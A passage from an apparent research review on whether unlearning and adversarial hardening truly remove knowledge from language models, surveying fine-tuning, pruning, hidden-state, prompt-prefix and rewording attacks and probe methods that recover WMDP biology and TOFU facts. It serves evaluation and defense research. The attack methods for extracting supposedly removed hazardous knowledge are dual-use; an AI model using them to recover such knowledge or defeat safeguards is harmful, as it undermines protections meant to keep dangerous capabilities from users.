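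Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether training an encoder to defeat an adversary removes demographic attributes from its output. They trained the encoder to turn tweets into vectors for one of two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary, a small neural network, tried to predict a demographic attribute from the vectors, and the encoder learned to make it fail. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would score 50%, and by the end of training the adversary was within four points of that. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier to predict the attribute, using the same architecture and data as the adversary.

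| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary encoder | Fresh classifier, hardened encoder | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Adversarial training reduced the leak, but anywhere from two-fifths to more than four-fifths of it remained when the adversary performed near chance. The fresh classifier was no more powerful than the adversary. It probably did better because the encoder was fixed by then, whereas the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept being trained to defeat it.

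Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave its loss up to five times the weight, and used up to ten adversaries at once. On sentiment and race, every larger adversary, and every non-standard weighting that still let the encoder learn its task, left a bigger leak than the standard setup. Using five adversaries reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% on race and from 58.5% to 54.1% on gender. With ten adversaries, or with the highest adversary weight on the sentiment task, the encoder failed to learn its main task. No setting removed the attributes completely, and combining the methods did not help.

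They also considered overfitting, in which the encoder and adversary remove the information from the training tweets but not from new ones. Overfitting would leave no leak in the training data, but newly trained classifiers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on that data.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, later weakened part of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues tested the age and gender classifiers on other collections of text. Accuracy mostly fell to about 50%, even for encoders trained without an adversary, so those classifiers had probably learned quirks of one sample. They did not retest race, where the original evidence is stronger. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier had predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets, although these came from the same corpus. Barrett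 and colleagues regard the main 2018 finding, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute, as unaffected.

This finding has also held up in newer work on images. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays while an adversary tried to identify the patient's sex. Across eight adversary strengths, with five random seeds, probes could still identify sex. They scored about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for networks trained without an adversary, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some other methods came close to real removal. Obliviator, for example, brought the probes down to 0.50–0.51, but the diagnostic score fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

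The information in these experiments is present in every input, since an X-ray shows signs of the patient's sex. Unlearning targets facts stored in the weights, which may be easier or harder to erase. The experiments are relevant to the narrower question of whether an adversary's failure at the end of training shows that no information remains.

### Attacks that fail because the search fails

Training can also make an attack fail without making the model robust, by disrupting the attacker's search. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied image classifiers trained against a fast attack that calculates the best direction in which to change an image, then takes a single step. They show that two very different models can minimize the training loss. In one, no small change to the image causes a mistake. In the other, small harmful changes still exist,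 but the loss surface is so sharply curved around each image that the single-step calculation points the wrong way.

A hardened classifier called Inception v3 showed signs of the second solution. It misclassified 26.6% of images under attacks calculated on it, and 36.3% under attacks calculated on a different, undefended classifier and copied over. The copied attacks worked better, even though they required no access to the hardened classifier, because hardening had made attacks harder to calculate on it without removing its weakness.

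LAT searches over several steps, which makes this failure less likely. When Yuan and colleagues attacked their hardened models, suffixes tuned on the original model did worse than suffixes tuned on the hardened one, which also suggests the failure did not occur there. But any claim that a hardened model resists attack should include the same comparison.

### The case for removal

The best argument that hardening could remove knowledge is that a model can resist a rich enough class of attacks only by removing it. If the class included every procedure that anyone could apply to the weights, a model that resisted them all would have nothing left to extract. A simpler version of this argument applies to the constructed example. Suppose the attacker leaves the hidden state unchanged and trains a new output layer to read the answer from it, as the attacker in PARS does. Setting the old output weight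 to zero no longer stops the attack, so resisting it requires changing r₂ itself.

This argument holds only if the attacker is good at reading answers out of the model and unable to supply them. An attacker that can write the answer into the hidden state, or teach it through fine-tuning, will succeed even against a model that never learned it. PARS only partly avoids this problem because it trains and scores its decoders on the same forget-set text, so the decoders can learn some of the answers themselves.

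The readers must also cover every usable encoding. Suppose training moved the answer in the constructed example into the product of r₂ and a third coordinate r₃, each +1 or −1 equally often. Neither coordinate alone is related to the answer, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would output 50% for every question, while a probe that can multiply would answer every question correctly. Parikh and colleagues found a similar case after one removal method, with linear probes near chance and nonlinear ones scoring between 0.83 and 0.91. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) had already warned that later users could recover a hidden attribute if their models were more powerful than those used to obscure it.

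Removing every limit on the readers would not work either. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argue in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that a network without randomness, whose layers keep different inputs distinct, cannot remove any information about its input, although rounding and some common activation functions can allow information to be lost. A reader with no limits could recover the question from any such hidden state and answer it from its own knowledge. The class of readers must be broad enough to catch every practical encoding but exclude readers that already know the facts, and nobody has specified such a class for language models.

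A second reply is that attacking several layers leaves fewer places where knowledge could remain concealed, but this depends on what the attacker does at each layer. If the attacker only changes hidden states, a zero output weight in the constructed example blocks the attack at every layer, because all the changes have to pass through the same output. Probes trained at several layers are harder to resist, since each probe must be unable to recover the answer from its layer.

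PARS attacks four layers at once. Reisizadeh and colleagues added it to NPO and tried to restore the MUSE news articles by fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. The score for reproducing articles word for word, 56.3 in the original model, rose back to 41.5 with plain NPO and 26.8 with PARS. The score for answering questions about the articles, originally 63.7, rose back to 50.1 with plain NPO and 45.3 with PARS. On TOFU, however, both methods scored 20.4 after the same kind of attack. Plain NPO has no attacker, so the comparison does not show how much attacking several layers helps.

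Even probes at every layer could miss facts that remain in the weights if early layers block their retrieval, as RMU's noise appears to do. This reply therefore holds only if the attacker can also undo such a block by changing the weights or the prompt.

Robustness sometimes extends beyond the attacks used in training. Casper and colleagues used LAT to defend against classes of attack not used in training and to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a planted trigger. Tramèr and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some generalisation. A classifier that resists a set of fixed attackers has bounded error against a future attacker, provided the future attacker is not much stronger on average. That condition is doubtful for a published model, because a hidden-state attack and a fine-tuning run differ in kind as well as strength.

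Concealment can generalise to new attacks, although generalisation counts against the idea that hardening merely teaches a model to recognise particular ones. In the constructed example, the attacker could change the hidden state by at most 2 units, but the version with a zero output weight resists changes of any size and any prompt that works by changing r₂. Anyone with the weights could still recover every answer by training a new output layer on a few labelled questions.

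## Results on attacks left out of training

Held-out attacks are those the developer did not use to train the model or choose its settings. They test removal better than the attacks the model was hardened against, and they are the best available substitute for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### When an attack becomes a target

An attack's failure is good evidence that knowledge was removed only if the attack would probably have worked on a model that still had the knowledge. Training a model to resist the attack weakens this evidence, because the model may learn to resist it while keeping the knowledge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it.

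Suppose one unlearned model in ten has lost the target facts, and an attack fails on 95% of those models and on 20% of the models that still store the facts. A model that resists the attack then has a 35% chance of having lost the facts. Now suppose developers harden every model against the attack without removing any more knowledge, so that the attack fails on 90% of the models that still store the facts. A model that resists it then has only about a 10% chance of having lost them, roughly the same as before the test.

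A developer can also spoil a test without training on it, for example by training twenty versions of a model with different settings, attacking them all and publishing the version with the lowest score. On a 1,000-question test, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lowest of twenty equally good versions will typically score almost 3 points below their average. More seriously, the chosen settings may block only this attack. A similar selection happens across a research field, because researchers seldom publish a defence that fails the well-known attacks.

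*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks may greatly overestimate unlearning because they use plain questions, and proposes resistance to adversarial prompts as a primary metric. This is a harder test for today's methods, but developers can optimize for it too if the prompts are fixed and public.

### Eleven attacks on sixty-five models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared hardened and ordinary unlearning under many attacks. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn the WMDP biology material with eight methods and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding a TAR model that its developers had released brought the total to 65 models. Only two of the eight methods, TAR and RMU with LAT, are hardened, meaning that they train against a simulated attacker.

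Five of the eleven attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to choose the added text, one searched for text to which the model assigns high probability, one used another language model to generate the text, and one used a hand-written prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model internally. One altered the token embeddings, one altered the hidden states, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model in different ways.

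To pick one checkpoint for each method, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

S = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

W₀ and W are the WMDP biology scores before and after unlearning, and U₀ and U measure general ability. Half of U comes from MT-Bench, which tests long written answers, and a quarter each from MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice exams. S is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that scores at chance on WMDP and loses no general ability. RMU, for example, lowered the WMDP score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.06, so S is (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45, or 0.84.

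This formula uses no attack results, so it cannot favor checkpoints that happen to resist the attacks. The table shows the highest-scoring checkpoint for each method. WMDP results are percentages, MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 1, and the gap closed is calculated from the other columns.

| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Gap closed by tampering | MT-Bench |
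|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Raises error on the forget set | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states toward a random vector | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | Does the same under a hidden-state attack | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Makes hidden states resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 0.71 |
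| ELM | Teaches the model to write as if it did not know the subject | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns hidden states at right angles to their old direction | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | Projects out directions that matter to the forget set | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% | 0.78 |

Prompt attacks regained between 1 and 14 points, and tampering regained more than 30 points for every method except TAR. Testing only with prompts would have suggested that several of these models had lost nearly all of the targeted knowledge. The original model also gained 5 points from the best prompt attack, so a rise of that size in an unlearned model may reflect better test-taking rather than recovered facts.

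Fine-tuning was usually the most effective form of tampering. For six of the eight methods, even the shortest run, which used biology papers from outside the forget set, raised the score by more than 25 points. Some of the other runs used papers from the forget set and could have taught the model a few of the answers, but that explains little of fine-tuning's effect.

### The TAR result

TAR did far better than the rest, rising only from 28% to 36%. But its MT-Bench score was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model, and its MMLU score fell from 64% to 54%. Che and colleagues report that the TAR models often struggled to write fluently, and they consider the resistance unremarkable for that reason. TAR's unlearning score was 0.09, the lowest of the eight methods.

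However, gradient difference damaged the model's writing as badly as TAR did, and tampering still brought its WMDP score back to 67%. Lost fluency therefore does not fully explain TAR's resistance. TAR must have done something more to make fine-tuning fail, as its developers intended.

Fine-tuning is not a held-out attack for TAR, because TAR simulates such attacks during training. The prompt attacks were held out and gained just 1 point, but they also gained little on several models whose knowledge fine-tuning recovered. TAR's 19% could therefore reflect real removal or training that blocks ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks designed to defeat such defences are a stronger test.

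### Two results on LAT that disagree

LAT does not train against fine-tuning, and in this comparison RMU with LAT did worse against it than RMU alone. The best tampering attack closed 70% of the gap for RMU, (57 − 26)/(70 − 26), and 84% for RMU with LAT, (64 − 32)/(70 − 32). Sheshadri and colleagues had found the opposite order on biology, 60% without LAT and 48% with it.

The two studies agree more closely on how many points the attacks restored. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering restored 31 points to RMU and 32 to RMU with LAT. LAT also made almost no difference to the points regained in Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier test. The disagreement comes from the scores before the attack. Adding LAT lowered RMU's score by 7 points in the earlier study, but the LAT checkpoint that Che and colleagues chose scored 6 points higher than their RMU checkpoint.

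Several differences between the studies could explain this. The earlier study used Zephyr-7B and the later one used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which may respond differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried several places for LAT's attacker to act and kept the best. If relearning scores influenced that choice, selection explains some of the advantage they reported. Che and colleagues list identical settings for RMU with and without LAT, so LAT may have needed tuning that it did not get. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference, since Ewart, Hadfield-Menell and Casper worked on both papers.

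The choice of checkpoint could also matter. The unlearning score combines forgetting with general ability, so choosing by that score can favor a checkpoint that has forgotten less but writes better. RMU with LAT had the higher MT-Bench score of the two, 0.71 against 0.68. A different checkpoint from the same run might have shown less of the unlearned knowledge both before and after the attack.

The attacks also differed in strength. Sheshadri and colleagues used one brief relearning attack on two texts, whereas Che and colleagues report the most successful of a battery of attacks. If LAT makes knowledge slower to recover without removing it, LAT will help against a weak attack but not a strong one. That would fit both results, but so would several of the other explanations.

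Chance could account for the whole disagreement. After relearning on biology, Sheshadri and colleagues' standard errors over three training runs were 5.8 points for RMU and 7.4 with LAT, so single runs differed by 10 points or more. The 7.3-point advantage they found for LAT is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4. Che and colleagues trained each method once, and if their runs vary as much, a 7-point difference in the other direction is weak evidence.

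These two comparisons therefore cannot establish whether LAT usually helps or hurts. In both, however, a hardened model regained many points under an attack its training had not simulated, which is more relevant to whether knowledge was removed. In the stronger test, the hardened model finished within 6 points of the original model.

### What a universal attack can supply

Che and colleagues tried to keep their attacks from supplying the answers by making every attack universal, meaning that a single piece of added text or a single change to the hidden states had to work for all questions. They developed the attacks on a small set of held-out questions, which left little opportunity for answers to the other questions to be built into an attack. A successful attack therefore suggests that the answers were already in the model.

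Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that even a universal prompt could contain answers to the test questions. They examined the optimized prefix that Łucki and colleagues had used to raise an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. A prefix that long can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 bits × 0.55), so they would fit.

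The actual requirement is even lower, because raising accuracy from 25% to 55% takes only about 0.3 bits per question, or fewer than 400 bits in total. The prefix has room for the answers, but that doesn't explain how they would get there. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on fewer than ten questions, which provide almost no information about the other thousand unless the test contains some shared pattern.

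To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the test until it had memorized the answers. They then optimized a prefix on that model using seven questions and gave the prefix to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the gain as knowledge injected through the prompt. But the original model had never unlearned anything, so the prefix may have helped it use what it already knew. Repeating the experiment on a model that never learned the biology would distinguish between the two explanations.

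Their finding that recovery depended on the answer format is harder to dismiss. With the optimized prefix, the unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of the questions but wrote out the right answer for only 26.3%. The attack seems to have restored the ability to choose among options more than the ability to state the fact. Che and colleagues measured recovery with WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so their percentages may also overstate how much of the knowledge an attacker could get the models to write out.

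### How predictable are unseen attacks?

Results on known attacks can help predict results on new ones only if some of the new attacks exploit the same weaknesses. To check for this overlap, Che and colleagues tabulated how many points each attack regained on each of 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of it, so a model's results on a few well-chosen attacks largely predict its results on the others.

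Two things make that figure less impressive. The 65 models come from just eight methods, and checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another. Fine-tuning also changed scores far more than prompts did, so it probably accounts for most of the total variation. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97), but tampering attacks correlated less strongly with prompt attacks and with each other.

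Tampering was more useful as a cautious bound on how much other attacks could recover. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text regained at least as many points as the best of the five prompt attacks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then tried an attack they had kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This is a particularly clean held-out test, since the people who trained the models could not have prepared for the attack.

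Che and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, testing each on a method left out of the fit. Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks did not help predict the average result across prompt attacks, which other prompt attacks already predicted well.

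Unseen attacks are therefore partly predictable, but this evidence comes mainly from unhardened models. The component analysis and the correlations weight each model by its unlearning score, so TAR counts for very little, and RMU with LAT is the only hardened method with much influence on the results. If developers started training against fine-tuning, its success rate could fall while other attacks kept working, and it would no longer be a cautious bound on their success. This hasn't happened with TAR so far, since fine-tuning still recovered more knowledge than prompts did.

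Predictions also transferred poorly to a different test. Che and colleagues replaced WMDP with the Institute's own biology questions and tested whether tampering results improved on predictions from the plain WMDP score. Most kinds of tampering added little, though pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text added more.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives a clearer example of attacks producing different results. It tested models unlearned by representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. Attacks that changed the weights often restored nearly all of the original accuracy. The logit lens passes hidden states from earlier layers through the model's output layer to see what they would predict. It found no forgotten knowledge in the same models, so anyone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

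### Prompts that contain no answers

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used much simpler attacks. They translated the WMDP biology questions, turned them into poems or conversations, replaced technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front of them. They tested the same eight methods, partly on models that Che and colleagues had released. The two hardened methods were again TAR and RMU with LAT.

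ELM failed badly against filler text in another language, which raised the accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap to the original model's 66.5%. The filler has nothing to do with biology and cannot have supplied any answers, so the model must have retained them. The same filler raised the accuracy of ELM versions of Mistral-7B and two Llama-3 models to between 47% and 59%.

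The other methods, including RMU with LAT, resisted the rewordings. TAR's score rose from 27.8% to at most 31.0%, and a Llama-3 model unlearned with RMU stayed at 28% or below on every rewording. The two hardened methods, TAR and RMU with LAT, did worse than the original model on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of the general exam, so Jang and colleagues suspect that some of their robustness comes from a general loss of ability. Gradient difference and RepNoise, which have no simulated attacker, showed the same combination of robustness and damage.

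Jang and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as examples of robust knowledge removal. For RMU, this conflicts with Che and colleagues' result that tampering closes 70% of the gap, and Jang and colleagues' own data also give reason for doubt. The Zephyr model unlearned with RMU gave a valid answer letter to only about 37% of the questions, and 39% of those answers were right. On the remaining questions it was near chance, even when scored by the letter it gave the highest probability. The questions it gave valid answers to may have been easier, but the model may also have kept some knowledge that it could express whenever the unlearning failed to disrupt its answer.

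### Searching for prompts that leak

Two studies from 2026 replace fixed rewordings with an automated search. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to reword a question, score how close the unlearned model's response comes to the forgotten answer, and reword the most promising versions again. The search can try thousands of rewordings for each question, and a question counts as recovered if any one of them succeeds.

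On 100 WMDP biology questions, the success rate ranged from 31% for gradient difference to 93% for a model trained to reply that it doesn't know. On TOFU, it ranged from 8% for gradient difference to 60% for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. Plain questions had recovered at most 5% of the TOFU facts from any model.

The WMDP figures are weak evidence of retained knowledge. A model that picked one of the four letters at random for each rewritten question would pick the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Real models do not choose so randomly, which is probably why some methods stayed near 30%, but the success rate still depends partly on how easily rewording changes a model's answer. The model that rewrites the questions also has the correct answer and words them to elicit it. In one published example, the rewritten question is about a different property from the original,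 but it still counts as a recovery.

TOFU answers are harder to guess, since they are written out and the questions are about fictional authors. But the rewriting model also has access to the answer here. It is told not to reveal it, but in one published example the prompt names the city that the unlearned model was supposed to have forgotten. Rybak and colleagues did not run the search on a model that had never learned the facts, so nobody can tell how many successes came from hints and lucky guesses.

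*REBEL* provides another reason to doubt that results on one attack predict results on others. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had nearly the same WMDP score, and relearning restored their knowledge at similar rates. But the prompt search succeeded on 60% of WMDP questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU the order reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it had unlearned two TOFU authors. They tested NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a variant that also rewards plausible alternative answers. Success rates averaged 72.8% to 84.3% over eight prompt styles, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Three of the four methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's standard measure of forgetting.

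The measure behind this result is generous, so the result is weak evidence that unlearning concealed almost nothing from a determined questioner. A language model graded each response from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. When a human checked ten responses, three of the automatic decisions were wrong. One response that counted as a leak said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A model with no training data about the author could have produced that response, so the comparison with 87.5% is hard to interpret without the leak rate for such a model.

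Some individual responses are much stronger evidence. When asked how one author's parents had influenced his work, the NPO model reproduced a long reference answer word for word, although the prompt contained none of it. The author is invented, so the answer must have come from the model's weights. NPO had therefore concealed at least that fact without removing it.

The model leaked information in 2.95% of cases when asked plain translated questions. Gupta and colleagues scored its responses by how much of the reference answer's wording they contained. This method could miss a correct answer if the model replied in the language of the question, especially in another script. That may be why they found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

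*REBEL* and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* add to the evidence that ordinary unlearning often conceals knowledge, but neither tested a hardened model, so it is unknown how such models would fare against adaptive prompt searches. Rybak and colleagues suggest that developers use the prompts their search finds as extra training data. That could make knowledge harder to elicit, but the search would then be one of the attacks covered in training, and its low success rate would no longer be evidence of resistance to a held-out attack.

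## What probes of hidden states find

Prompt attacks and fine-tuning reveal knowledge only when it reaches the model's output. Anyone with the weights can also examine the hidden states directly, using a linear probe, the logit lens or a generative probe. These methods have produced opposite results on the same unlearned model, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the method can miss.

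### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical recipe for factual knowledge. The experimenter pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, runs both texts through the frozen model, and saves the hidden state h of the last token at every layer. The probe for each layer then estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

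P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b. The experimenter picks the best layer using one set of questions and reports its score on another, because the best of 32 layers can score well by luck on the questions used to pick it.

A probe's high score on new questions shows that some direction in the hidden state separates right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model relies on that direction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses this difference between available information and information the model uses. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, demonstrated the difference on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained probes to recognise passages the model had memorised, such as software licences, and then deleted the direction a probe was reading. At that layer, the probe's accuracy in excess of a control fell from 0.64 to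 0.16. The model still recited the passages, and the probability of a typical token fell by only 5% to 11%.

A score near chance rules out even less, because it means only that the probe found no single direction separating the labels in the layers and on the prompts that the experimenter tried. The probe would miss a nonlinear encoding, or a fact that the weights store but the model doesn't retrieve on those prompts.

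### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe is trained on right answers, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model kept. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) did with image classifiers. A linear probe recovered the forgotten class with 98.2% accuracy from the original network and 45.1% from a network retrained without that class. The retrained network had presumably learned visual features from the other classes, which the probe combined to recognise the missing one. In that setting, a score of 45% after unlearning would be no evidence of retention. For many unlearning methods, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports scores close to the original model's, which are much harder to attribute to the probe's training.

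Probing language models requires the same caution. Rupa and Andy trained probes to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases that the model had not memorized. As a control, they trained new probes to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorized. In the middle layers, the control probes scored roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B, where guessing gives 0.5. Without the control, a reader would have taken those scores as evidence of memorization. Subtracting the control score still left an average signal of 0.32 across the layers of Pythia-70M, but a copy of the network with random weights produced 0.19.

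Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used a retrained model as the control on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They trained pairs of linear probes, one on the original model and one on the unlearned model, to classify whether a text belonged to the forget set, and required the two probes' predictions to agree. The information available to both probes is a lower bound on what survived unlearning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this bound was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained model. Every method therefore left some trace of the forget set, but the probes tested only whether a text belonged to that set, so a model could retain such a trace without being able to supply any of the facts.

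A control can also expose a faulty test. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) recommends first trying a measurement on models with a known history. In its experiments, a retrained reference model scored 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, once the comparison texts came from the same pool as the forgotten texts and were not in the fine-tuning data. The benchmark's original comparison texts had not met that condition.

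### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, as if that state were the last. If W and b are the output layer's weights and h⁽ˡ⁾ is the state at layer l, the token scores are roughly

W h⁽ˡ⁾ + b

For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter compares the scores of A, B, C and D at each layer. The lens needs no training, so it cannot have learned the answers from labelled examples. If it picks the right letters far more often than chance, the model's own computation must have produced them, although reporting the best layer inflates the accuracy slightly.

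A null result is weak evidence because earlier layers may represent an answer along directions that the output layer doesn't read. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found such a case in Pythia-6.9B. During pretraining, a linear probe could detect from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer could express it. The lens can also miss answers in models that plainly know them. When Łucki and colleagues applied it to the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers to the WMDP biology questions became readable only around layer 19 of 32, so a null result in the first half of the network would be uninformative about any version of that model.

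*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes a variant called the tuned lens, which learns a separate decoder for each layer. This can correct for differences between layers, but it again requires training, and therefore a control if the training text covers the forgotten subject.

### One model, two verdicts

Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens and several attacks to the same models. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used to train the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, where chance is 25%.

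| How the researchers read or attacked the model | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized prompt prefix | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning of selected weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Brief fine-tuning on forget-set text | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removal of directions from hidden states | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

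RMU removed the most knowledge as measured by the logit lens, but the least as measured by the best attack on each method. Removing directions from its hidden states brought its score back to the original model's level. That attack used the original model to find the directions, but a version without access to it still reached 54.6%, so the unlearned weights must have held much of the knowledge. RMU's results on the cybersecurity questions were similar. The logit lens reached 30.0%, while three of the attacks reached between 41.6% and 41.8%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

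Both conclusions can be correct, because the lens reads only the hidden states that a prompt produces, and RMU fills those states with noise. Each successful attack changed the prompt, the weights or the hidden states, which allowed the later layers to function normally.

The lens did better on the other two models, recovering 9 points more than the ordinary output from NPO and 20 points more from DPO, without any training. A positive result from the lens is therefore useful evidence of concealment, even though a null result is poor evidence of removal.

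### The same weights with another prompt

Jang and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of the public RMU model that Łucki and colleagues had attacked. Like the developers of RMU, they found no meaningful information about the answers at any layer. But the attacks had recovered almost all of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove, so knowledge can be recoverable even when linear probes don't find it.

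Their probes of ELM show how much a null result can depend on the prompt. The foreign-language filler that had brought back ELM's answers also raised the probes' accuracy, although the weights were the same. Probing only the plain questions would have missed knowledge that became readable when the filler was added.

This result also casts doubt on Jang and colleagues' explanation that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output while leaving the internal representations intact. If that were so, the probes should have scored just as well on the plain questions. The suppression seems instead to begin before the layers where the answer would otherwise appear, as it does in RMU. Jang and colleagues report probe results only for RMU and ELM, not for the hardened methods, LAT and TAR.

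### Probes that write out an answer

A linear probe for a multiple-choice test has to get only one choice right. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning can scramble that choice while leaving enough in the hidden states to write out the answer. Their generative probe is a new output layer, trained separately for each layer of the unlearned model. It starts as a copy of the model's own output layer. The rest of the model stays frozen while training adjusts the new weights W⁽ˡ⁾ to minimise

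−Σₜ log P(aₜ | W⁽ˡ⁾, h⁽ˡ⁾(q, a₁…aₜ₋₁))

Here q is a forget-set question, aₜ is the t-th token of its correct answer, and h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state at layer l after the model has read the question and the earlier tokens. Only errors on answer tokens count. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the forget-set questions until it stopped improving. They then tested whether it could write answers to the other 20%.

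| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | How they scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the correct wording |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from 1 to 4 by a language model |

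SAM is NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, the weight-perturbation form of hardening. It is the only method in this table that trains against a simulated attacker. SURE is designed to survive rounding of the weights to lower precision.

For almost every method on TOFU, the probes recovered more from the hidden states than appeared in the ordinary output. On MUSE, they reproduced a significant amount of article text from several layers, including in models whose output scored near zero. On questions about the articles, probes in the final layers scored higher than the output. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO left almost nothing in the output on WMDP, but the probes still recovered substantial content.

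Among the WMDP models that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Linear probes had also given no sign that RMU retained the unlearned knowledge, but generative probes recovered substantially more from it than from the other models. The change of task may explain the difference. The researchers had rewritten the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which may trigger less of RMU's noise, and the generative probe could draw on a new hidden state after every token. A nonlinear encoding cannot be the reason, because the generative probe is also linear, with one matrix turning each hidden state into token scores.

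### How much could the generative probe have learned?

These probes can learn a great deal from their training questions. For Llama-2-7B, the new output layer has about 131 million adjustable weights, in 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns. Holding out 20% of the questions for testing prevents the probe from memorizing the test answers, but training on related questions may still help it answer them.

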